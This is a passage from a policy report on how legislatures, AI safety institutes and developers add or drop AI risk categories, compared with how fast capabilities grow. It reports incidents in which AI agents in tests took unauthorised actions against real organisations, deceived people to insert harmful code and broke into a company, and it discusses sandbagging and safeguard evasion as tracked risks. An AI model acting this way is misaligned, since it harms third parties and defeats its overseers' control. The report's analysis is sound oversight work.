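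Audits may still influence the list indirectly. The developer must publish the report, with permitted redactions, within 30 days of receiving it, and send copies to the agency and the Attorney General, the two bodies involved in the yearly recommendations. If several auditors found that companies interpreted the same entry in very different ways, the agency would have good evidence for proposing clearer wording. Auditors might not notice a missing hazard, though, because they have to check companies against the current law.

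Illinois also lets a federal standard replace more of the state law than California does. The agency must designate a federal document if its incident-reporting duties, treatment of catastrophic risk and audit requirements are equivalent to those in the Act. A developer can then choose to comply with the federal standard instead of the Act. If a developer chose a designated standard that covered an extra hazard, Illinois law would bind the developer to that standard, even though the General Assembly had never voted on the hazard.

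The similarity of the three laws could speed up or hold back changes to them. A large developer is likely to publish one framework for the whole country, so if one state added a hazard, the company might well manage that hazard everywhere, and the first state to act could set the standard for the others. But legislators may hesitate to depart from a definition that three states share. New York rewrote its law partly to match California's, and Levi and colleagues already describe the state laws as an "emerging patchwork".

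### Voluntary auditors in California

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws on outside assessments of AI systems, SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither changes the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53. CIO Dive reported that SB 813 covers how verification organisations can assess AI systems and models, and that AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

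Under SB 813, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations". Each applicant must propose its tests and methods and show that it can assess an AI system's risks. The law contains no list of risks, so an approved organisation could test for manipulation, or for help with cyberattacks, without waiting for the Legislature to amend SB 53. The agency must regularly revise its criteria as technology and professional standards develop, and it can do so without a new law.

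The weakness is that the bill does not require developers to get an audit from one of these organisations to operate in California. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. Developers still have some legal incentive to commission an audit. If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. A company that expects lawsuits over a new hazard might commission an audit before any regulator asks for one.

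The verification organisations must send yearly reports on their standards and methods to the agency and the Legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after their approval, so any approved in January 2028 would first report in January 2029 or later. The agency must also convene working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies and report their findings to the Legislature. SB 813 sets no date for the agency's report, so it could come earlier. It might also give legislators a broader view of new hazards than SB 53's review of coverage.

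The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes an earlier version of the bill, as amended in January, that would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. The final law instead gives the work to an existing agency, so California still has no body whose main task is to track AI hazards and propose changes to the law.

AB 1405, which concerns auditors' conduct, seems even less likely to affect which risks developers assess. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), it became law on the same day as SB 813. A 2025 version analysed by the California State Assembly covered only audits that a state law required an independent auditor to carry out. SB 53 requires no such audit. Large developers only have to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, so the 2025 version would not have covered assessments they commission voluntarily.

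### Federal pre-emption

A state list can also lose its effect without any decision by the state, through federal pre-emption. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law".

Congress could pre-empt only part of the state laws. If it set national rules on AI and biological weapons and barred states from having their own, the duties on biological weapons might lapse in all three states while those on loss of control continued. The definitions in the state laws would stay the same, so someone who read only those laws would not notice the change. Federal rules might protect people as well or better, but states would no longer decide what the rules on that hazard covered.

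The federal government has also put financial pressure on the states. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, Government Technology reported that a new executive order sought to limit states' authority over AI and that states that did not comply risked losing federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but the threat of losing funding could make legislators less willing to add new duties. The order did not stop New York from signing its law or Illinois from passing its own the following July.

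SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A company that supplies models to the federal government might therefore be exempt from a duty that its competitors must still meet.

Cities and counties have little power to regulate risks that the state laws omit. SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since 1 January 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. If a city council in either state wanted developers to assess a hazard missing from the list, it would generally have to persuade the state legislature to add it.

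## How do government AI institutes take up or drop a testing domain?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can add or drop a testing domain as soon as the officials in charge decide to. Neither institute has a statutory risk list, so officials have no text to amend and no legal test to meet. The UK still has no comprehensive AI law, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that the executive branch created CAISI, which lacks formal authorisation from Congress.

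In autumn 2026 the US centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had issued an order on 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), and told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of AI in official documents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Only the vocabulary seems to have changed. The two institutes' renamings in 2025 are more informative, because ministers used both to announce new priorities.

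### What decides the domains

Ministers have made the clearest changes, but an institute also needs models to test, money and people who understand the hazard.

AISI gets models before their release under voluntary agreements with developers, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. In September 2026 the institute said in a letter that nobody outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model. The White House had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until it had reviewed them. On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When access is withheld, a domain can stay on the institute's programme while its staff have no new model to test.

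The US centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). On 24 October 2026, the British government promised AISI another £120 million (*Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, The Straits Times). It also put £100 million into a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats, so some of the UK's expertise on biological risk may develop outside AISI.

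Both institutes borrow specialists from elsewhere in government. The US centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), runs a testing taskforce with experts from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. This arrangement probably favours hazards that other agencies already study, such as cyber-attacks and pathogens.

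Published agendas give outsiders only limited warning of what the US centre will test. Its chief of staff presented five focus areas in March 2026, in slides from NIST (2026): spreading AI through the US economy, shaping international conditions for American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. Outsiders could not tell from these whether the centre would test for loss of control. NIST has also published open research questions, but these are about how to measure AI systems well, not which dangers to measure.

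### Domains taken up and dropped since 2023

| Date | Change | Stated reason | Outside input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2025 | AISI takes up criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse images | Protecting citizens from crime | The Home Office joins as a partner; no sign of a public consultation |
| 14 February 2025 | AISI drops bias and freedom of speech | Others are dealing with them | No sign of a public consultation |
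| 3 June 2025 | The US centre takes up foreign influence through adversaries' AI | A focus on national security and "demonstrable risks" | No sign of a public consultation |
| 16 October 2026 | The US centre issues guidance on agents that act outside their operators' control | Helping developers to prevent and handle incidents | Members of a NIST consortium comment |

The UK government founded AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, mainly to study chemical and biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI. Meyer (2025) reported that it also worked on societal risks such as misinformation and bias. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, ended the work on bias when he renamed the institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, said that AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom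 of speech" and announced a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

Kyle explained the decision to a parliamentary committee ten days later, in a letter published by UK Parliament (2025). He wrote that the new focus matched what the public expected of such an institute, and that other work was already addressing bias and free speech. The second reason is sensible if true, since two public bodies gain little from running the same tests. But the committee received the letter after the decision, too late to influence it. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*).

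Officials also disagreed with their critics about whether anything had changed. Kyle said the institute's work would stay the same, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that its focus had been on security "from the start", as Fortune (2025) reported. If Hogarth is right, the government mostly dropped a subject that AISI had barely studied. Outsiders can't easily check this without an official list of domains from before and after the announcement.

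US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the risks it would evaluate, and added "malign foreign influence" through adversaries' AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). In April 2026 the centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, NIST reported. This is only partial evidence that the centre took up foreign influence as a testing domain, because testing an adversary's model is not the same as testing for foreign influence.

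The October 2026 guidance covers AI agents that take significant actions without being told to and breach their operators' controls. The centre published it with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, three months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the company Hugging Face. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes ten voluntary practices, including strict limits on network access and working shutdown procedures. The practices cover how developers can run their own tests safely, and do not commit the centre to doing its own tests for this behaviour.

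Building a good test for a domain takes much longer than naming the domain, which a minister can do in a day. The US centre and the company Scale AI announced a partnership in February 2025 and released their first joint benchmark about 20 months later, in October 2026. It has 600 chemistry questions that could serve both harmless and harmful purposes, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale tested roughly 30 models, which answered about half the questions correctly, and the best score was about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. The centre may have used other chemical tests in the meantime, so it did not necessarily go 20 months without one.

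### The UK tests of July 2026

AISI's response to a set of cyber tests in July 2026 shows how fast an institute can act on a new finding. The tests were routine, and staff had not set out to study the behaviour they found.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes tests meant to compare a new cyber range, a simulated network in which an AI agent tries to solve a security challenge, with an existing one. The institute's staff ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in all. To see the models' full abilities, they gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

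In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent deceived people while trying to get harmful code into a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

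Mythos 5 acted outside its task in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%, but these figures are poor estimates of how often the models would do so elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used material it had left online, so the runs were not independent. Some task instructions also misled agents into believing they could not succeed within the rules. AISI doesn't yet know how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Still, some agents acted outside their task even when they had everything they needed to solve it as intended, so faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation.

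AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute published its findings on 4 August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By then it had decided to restrict internet access, introduce live monitoring and search its past tests for similar behaviour. It also planned an outside review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and needed no vote or legal amendment for any of these steps.

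Loss of control had been among AISI's subjects since 2023, so that week the institute extended an existing concern to tests it had designed to measure hacking skill, rather than adding a new domain. The week also doesn't include the time before the discovery. AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It could have reconsidered at any time, but it had no deadline for doing so.

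### What the institutes cannot do

Neither institute's findings are binding on developers. AISI could stop its own tests of Mythos 5, but it could not order Anthropic to change the model or keep it off the market. Its results can still matter indirectly. For example, signatories to the EU's Code may have to consider them.

The US government has also been careful to keep its testing voluntary. In April 2026, Anthropic alarmed officials by limiting the release of its Mythos Preview model because of its hacking abilities, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). About two months later, on 2 June, Trump signed an executive order setting up a federal testing programme for cyber risks. The order asks developers to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release, but rules out any mandatory licence. The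 Treasury, the NSA and other agencies are to develop classified cyber benchmarks, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised the testing framework in August without publishing it, so outsiders can't see which capabilities would trigger a test.

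An institute can also stop publishing its results. By August 2026 members of Congress were asking why the US centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the administration fired one director within days of hiring him in April, and that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Two former officials anonymously told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could tone down findings that the industry dislikes, while others think closer contact could bring the centre more money and influence. The centre may still be testing in every domain that Lutnick named, but its published record would look much the same if it had dropped one.

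### Should the institutes have to follow a published procedure?

The best argument for letting the institutes choose what to test is that starting a test is much less burdensome than imposing a duty. When the Commission adds a use to Annex III, thousands of companies may have to change what they do, so it makes sense to demand evidence first. If AISI spends three months testing for a hazard that turns out to be imaginary, it has wasted some staff time and learned something. Requiring proof of harm before testing would also be circular, because the proof often comes from the tests.

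Some secrecy about tests is useful. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models learn widely circulated tests, which makes their scores less meaningful. This is a reason to hide the questions, but institutes could publish the names of the domains without revealing the questions.

The argument for a procedure is strongest when an institute drops a domain. Critics can dispute the results it publishes in a new domain, but a removal leaves them no results to dispute and gives the people affected nowhere to appeal. The UK government did announce that it was dropping bias as a testing domain, though no rule required it to.

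A light procedure could address most of these concerns without slowing anyone down. Each institute could publish its current domains, start new ones at any time, and give notice and reasons before it stopped one. It could also set dates for reconsidering risky test conditions, which might have led AISI to question open internet access before July. The main drawback is that ministers would have to defend a removal before it took effect. They might keep a domain on the list but give it no money, so the notice would also have to cover staff and spending.

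### Proposals to change the institutes' remits

In the UK, Narayan announced on 12 October 2026 that AISI would work with the National Cyber Security Centre and others in government on ways to contain incidents involving AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the government also plans to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to address loss of control and the reporting of serious incidents. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who objected that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Even the reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services that an AI system attacks.

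A private member's bill would ban "artificial superintelligence", defined as AI that could seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting around human authorities. The government would have to monitor and restrict the inputs needed to build it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). That could give a body such as AISI a subject set by law for the first time. But private members' bills rarely become law, and this one had no government backing. Its second reading was due on 13 November 2026.

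In the US, a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives published a draft bill in June 2026 that would establish the centre in law and give it $100 million a year, ten times its current budget, for three years. The centre would evaluate AI systems and write voluntary standards. A bipartisan Senate bill would also authorise it to develop guidance and benchmarks, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. A statute would make it harder for a commerce secretary to remake or close the centre, but as FedScoop describes the two bills, the centre and its department would still choose which hazards to test for.

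The White House could act sooner. On 4 October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and asked it to recommend by 1 February 2027 how the government should oversee AI. Clayton says the force is considering mandatory incident reports. *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, reports that within two weeks the force had asked the president's science advisers to examine three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and model control and accountability. Trump could instruct the centre to follow any recommendations about its testing without waiting for Congress.

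## Do developers' own risk lists change faster, and do the laws hold them to it?

A company can change its own risk list immediately, and since 2025 companies have both added and dropped risks. The EU's Code requires signatories to assess its four specified systemic risks regardless of their own lists, while California's SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish and explain a material change within 30 days.

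SB 53 and the Code both leave the details to the developer's framework. SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, but the company chooses the capability thresholds and the tests. Signatories to the Code also define their own risk tiers. A company can therefore tighten or loosen what the rules require of it in practice without any legislature or regulator acting.

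### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have changed

In its first framework, a trial version from 2023, OpenAI tracked four risks: cybersecurity, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats, persuasion and model autonomy. It dropped persuasion in the second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and divided the remaining risks into two groups. For one group, the "tracked categories", the company tests every major release and prepares safeguards. The tracked categories are now biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, which used to be part of model autonomy.

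OpenAI uses the term "research categories" for hazards that it studies but that do not meet its criteria for tracking. It moved nuclear and radiological threats into this group, along with the rest of model autonomy, and added sandbagging (when a model underperforms on tests) and the undermining of safeguards.

Five months later, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The entry covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). To test for this, Google DeepMind (2026) measures participants' attitudes, randomly assigns them to a group without AI or to one of two groups with different degrees of AI steering, and then measures their attitudes and behaviour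 again. The company still called the new entry "exploratory".

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still covers harmful manipulation in version 3.1 and has a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, a model's ability to hide what it is doing and to understand its own circumstances. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, dates the four versions to May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026, seven to nine months apart. It adds that only the latest came without a press release, so anyone relying on company news could have missed it.

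Anthropic has also revised its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with such policies, but it cites version 2.2 of Anthropic's, which the company has since replaced. The paper therefore can't be relied on to show which risks Anthropic tracks now.

| Date | Company and document | Change to the list |
|---|---|---|
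| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Drops persuasion, demotes nuclear and radiological threats, tracks self-improvement separately |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | Adds harmful manipulation |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | Keeps harmful manipulation, introduces tracked levels |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, a new document | Lists the Code's four risks, including harmful manipulation |
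| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI, rewrite of the Preparedness Framework announced | Names no risk to add or drop |

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which mostly dates back to 2023, because its models are approaching or reaching the framework's highest thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In its announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described stricter monitoring and isolation of its models but did not say which risks the new framework would cover.

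On 1 September 2026, OpenAI was still using the April 2025 version. In *Path to Astra*, it applied that version to declare that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI does not seem to have published the rewrite by mid-November, as its *Safety* news page shows no new framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, described new processes such as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

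In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It didn't do so, but it changed its practice much faster than its document. On 7 August, it concluded that Astra might be at the Critical level, and by 18 August it had paused some training for two weeks and required monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools. A company's published list can therefore be out of date even when its engineers have already reacted to a hazard.

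OpenAI may also have to decide in the rewrite how to classify autonomous behaviour. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, yet the April 2025 framework listed long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards only as research categories. Promoting them to tracked categories would change the list substantially, but OpenAI has not said it will.

### Did persuasion fail OpenAI's own criteria?

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. It wrote that persuasion did not fit them and pointed to its definition of severe harm, but it did not assess persuasion against each criterion. The last column of this table therefore gives this report's own assessment of whether persuasion would meet each one.

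| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Does persuasion meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the capability to severe harm | Probably, for example by inciting mass violence |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Partly; a test can detect changed opinions, but not what follows from them |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Doubtful; a manipulated election might cause neither |
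| Net new | Not possible at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021 | Probably; few campaigns could afford millions of personal conversations |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can undo it | Disputable; opinions shift slowly, but elections are rarely rerun |

The removal is defensible on these criteria, mainly because of how OpenAI defines severity. It counts deaths, injuries and economic damage, so harm to democratic institutions matters only if it leads to one of these. Someone who considers a stolen election a severe harm in itself would reject that definition before considering the other four criteria.

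OpenAI applied a looser standard to AI self-improvement than to mass manipulation. Faster AI research doesn't kill anyone by itself, but the company justified tracking it by saying that a rapid acceleration could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". The same could be said of mass manipulation. There is still a reasonable argument for treating the two differently, because a sudden acceleration could overwhelm the oversight that protection from every other risk depends on.

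The criteria also don't explain why OpenAI didn't make persuasion even a research category, the group for hazards that fall short of the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI argued that many persuasion risks need systemic or societal solutions, and said in its announcement that it would handle them through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. These measures may well reduce harm, but they include no capability threshold at which the company has to hold back a model.

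Another weakness is that OpenAI published the criteria in the same document that removed persuasion, so nobody could check the decision against a standard set beforehand. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company's recent models had already risen to "medium" risk for persuasion. OpenAI abolished the low and medium levels in the same update, saying they had played no operational role.

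Fortune (2025) reported both praise for the clearer categories and criticism of the removal of persuasion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key risk areas, and warned that the company's change log was incomplete. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised OpenAI for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, but welcomed the update overall and noted that it "wasn't strictly required".

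### OpenAI's second list

Since then, the Code and SB 53 have begun to apply, and OpenAI has written a separate document for them, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework the Code requires. It lists the same four risks as the Code, including harmful manipulation.

Manipulation thus returned to a public OpenAI list just over 13 months after the company removed persuasion. The Code is the obvious explanation, since OpenAI wrote the document to show how it meets its legal duties. But OpenAI (2026) also said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and that framework still omits persuasion.

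OpenAI sets out three risk tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN threats and loss of control, but none for the new entry, harmful manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and does not yet estimate the probability and severity of those risks, although it does so for the other three domains. The Code requires measurable tiers and such estimates for all four. The published text is hard to reconcile with these requirements, but it is only a summary, and the version for the AI Office may contain more.

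OpenAI's explanation is that monitoring after release often works better against influence operations than testing before release. That is plausible for a coordinated campaign, which becomes visible only when many accounts act together. But Google DeepMind's studies suggest that a company can measure at least part of the danger before release.

The Code and SB 53 both list nuclear and radiological threats, but OpenAI's CBRN tiers describe only biological and chemical threats in any detail. OpenAI says that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information, and that it will keep working on threat models with national security officials. A company can therefore be legally required to list a risk and still lack a usable test for it.

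OpenAI's two documents also set different thresholds for harm. The Frontier Governance Framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, in line with SB 53. The Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A manipulation risk could easily meet the first threshold but not the second.

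### What the laws require when a framework changes

SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. A developer that makes a material modification must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, so the public may learn of a change only after the company has started to apply it. No agency has to approve the change, and SB 53 neither defines "material" nor sets a standard for the justification.

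OpenAI has written these duties into its procedures. Its legal department oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework, and the company presents material updates to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. It promises to publish the changes and its reasons for them within 30 days, and to reassess the framework at least every 12 months.

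The publication duty may not cover every list that matters, though. If OpenAI dropped another risk from the Preparedness Framework without changing the Frontier Governance Framework, it could argue that it had not modified its framework under SB 53. It might well announce the change anyway, as it did with an earlier one in April 2025, before SB 53 existed.

The Code is stricter and requires signatories to assess at least every 12 months whether their framework is still adequate, and sooner if they have reason to believe it isn't. They must record what they changed and why, and give the AI Office the updated version within five business days of confirming it.

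They must also look for systemic risks beyond the four on the Code's list, in three steps:

1. The company compiles a list of risks that its model could pose, using outside research, experience with similar models, reports of incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the AI Office.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk, such as how quickly the harm could spread and which capabilities could cause it.
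3. It decides which of these risks are systemic, and then assesses them alongside the specified four.

Signatories search for other risks with each model, so a new hazard can become part of a company's assessment without a revision of the Code, but one signatory might test for a hazard that another dismisses. OpenAI's public list contains only the four specified risks. This doesn't prove that the company found no others, because signatories send the results of their searches to the AI Office.

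### What if a developer dropped harmful manipulation?

Suppose a large developer deleted harmful manipulation from its framework and stopped testing for it.

| Regime | Must the developer assess manipulation? | What happens after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | The developer publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, if the change is material |
| The Code, for signatories | Yes | The AI Office receives the new version and can act on the omission |
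| The AI Act, for non-signatories | Only if manipulation is a systemic risk of the model | The AI Office can ask how the developer manages its systemic risks |

In California, a developer could probably delete manipulation from its framework lawfully, because manipulation is not one of SB 53's catastrophic risks. The developer might not even have to announce the deletion. SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, so a lawyer could argue that the manipulation section was never part of the legal framework and that deleting it was not a material modification. The Attorney General could seek a penalty if the developer failed to publish a material change, but not because its reasons for the change were poor. New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk the same way, so their laws would not require the developer to keep the section either.

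Under the Code, a signatory would still have to assess manipulation after the deletion. If it released a new model without doing so, it would be breaking its commitment, and the AI Office could investigate and impose a fine if it found a breach of Article 55.

The developer could try to avoid this by leaving the Code. The AI Office would then have to argue that manipulation was a systemic risk under the Act's general definition, an argument it doesn't need to make with signatories. It would have a fairly good case, since the Act's recitals refer to negative effects on democratic processes, but the dispute would take time.

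A developer is more likely to keep a risk domain on its list and do little about it than to delete it. Outsiders will find this harder to detect than a deletion, because the list still looks complete and the developer has no change to publish or justify. How the AI Office treats signatories that have no tiers for manipulation will matter more than whether their frameworks mention it.

### Useful speed or self-regulation?

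Supporters of letting developers revise their own risk lists can point out that this needs no consultation, objection period or vote, and that developers see what their models can do before anyone else does. The best example is OpenAI's decision to track self-improvement. The Code's drafters had removed automated AI research as a separate entry by December 2024, and four months later OpenAI set its own thresholds for it. A model reaches the highest one if it can fully automate AI research, or if for several months it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024. Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires a separate threshold for automated AI research.

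Google DeepMind may have added harmful manipulation to its risk list in response to the Code, which Google has signed and which had listed the risk under the same name ten weeks earlier. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) also refers to severe risks from "high-impact capabilities", a term that the AI Act uses. The company may have had its own reasons as well, and it added the risk a week before California enacted a law that leaves manipulation out. But the case is at least as good evidence that a legal list prompts companies to add risks as it is that companies add them before the law does.

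Critics object that regulated companies can choose which risks they are accountable for. OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its risk list is the clearest support for this objection. OpenAI wrote the definition of severe harm and applied it to its own products without needing anyone's consent, at a time when its models were becoming more persuasive. Companies also have a commercial interest in convincing chatbots. There is no evidence that this interest influenced OpenAI, and the company kept tracking self-improvement, where its commercial interest is at least as strong.

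The critics' case is weaker where the law sets a minimum list of risks, because companies can add to the list but cannot drop the risks that legislators or drafters considered most important. The Code sets such a minimum for manipulation, but SB 53 does not. Even a minimum list works only if someone checks the tests for each risk, and OpenAI's missing tiers suggest that this is harder than checking which risks are listed.

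## How do these procedures compare with the speed at which hazards appear?

AI capabilities are growing much faster than any of these lists can change. But when AI agents broke into outside companies in 2026, the official response was slow mainly because the break-ins were discovered and disclosed late and enforcement powers had not yet started. The lists did not cause the delay, since the EU's Code already covered both cyber offence and loss of control.

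### Six doublings between reviews

A common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do a software task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR, it rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months under a stricter measure that requires the model to succeed 80% of the time.

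The European Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years. If task length doubles every four months, it would double six times in two years. Models that could do one-hour tasks at one review could therefore do 64-hour tasks, or about eight working days, at a review two years later. The same calculation works for the other procedures, using the durations estimated in earlier sections.

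| Procedure | Time | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Fast revision of the Code | 5 months | 2.4 times |
| Ordinary bill in California | 12 months | 8 times |
| Revision of the Code at the pace of 2024–25 | 16 months | 16 times |
| Typical delegated act on Annex III | 21 months | 38 times |
| Longest planned interval between reviews of the Code | 24 months | 64 times |
| Interval between reviews of Annex III's area headings | 48 months | 4,096 times |

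These results depend a lot on the doubling time. Time horizons would grow about 11-fold in two years if they doubled every seven months, the rate METR measured for 2019 to 2025, and almost 300-fold if they doubled every 89 days, the rate it calculated in January 2026 for models since 2024. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and it could report only that Claude Mythos Preview reached "at least" 16 hours. So nobody can yet check whether the trend continues to 64 hours, and the 4,096 figure is purely an extrapolation.

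Recent models also did better on the UK institute's cyber tasks than the earlier trend predicted. In separate simulations, the institute switched off the cyber filters on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

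### Why growth in capability is not growth in harm

A model that can complete tasks 64 times as long is not 64 times as dangerous, because the time horizon measures software work in test conditions, and harm also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards it has and how well potential victims defend themselves. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. Harm could also grow faster than task length, because a small improvement might let a model complete the last step of an attack that had always failed.

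In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen said that advanced AI can create the code to exploit a weakness in minutes or hours, and that a major vulnerability can cost over €1 million on the grey market. These figures describe the speed and price of an attack, so they are closer to harm than a time horizon is, but they don't count successful attacks.

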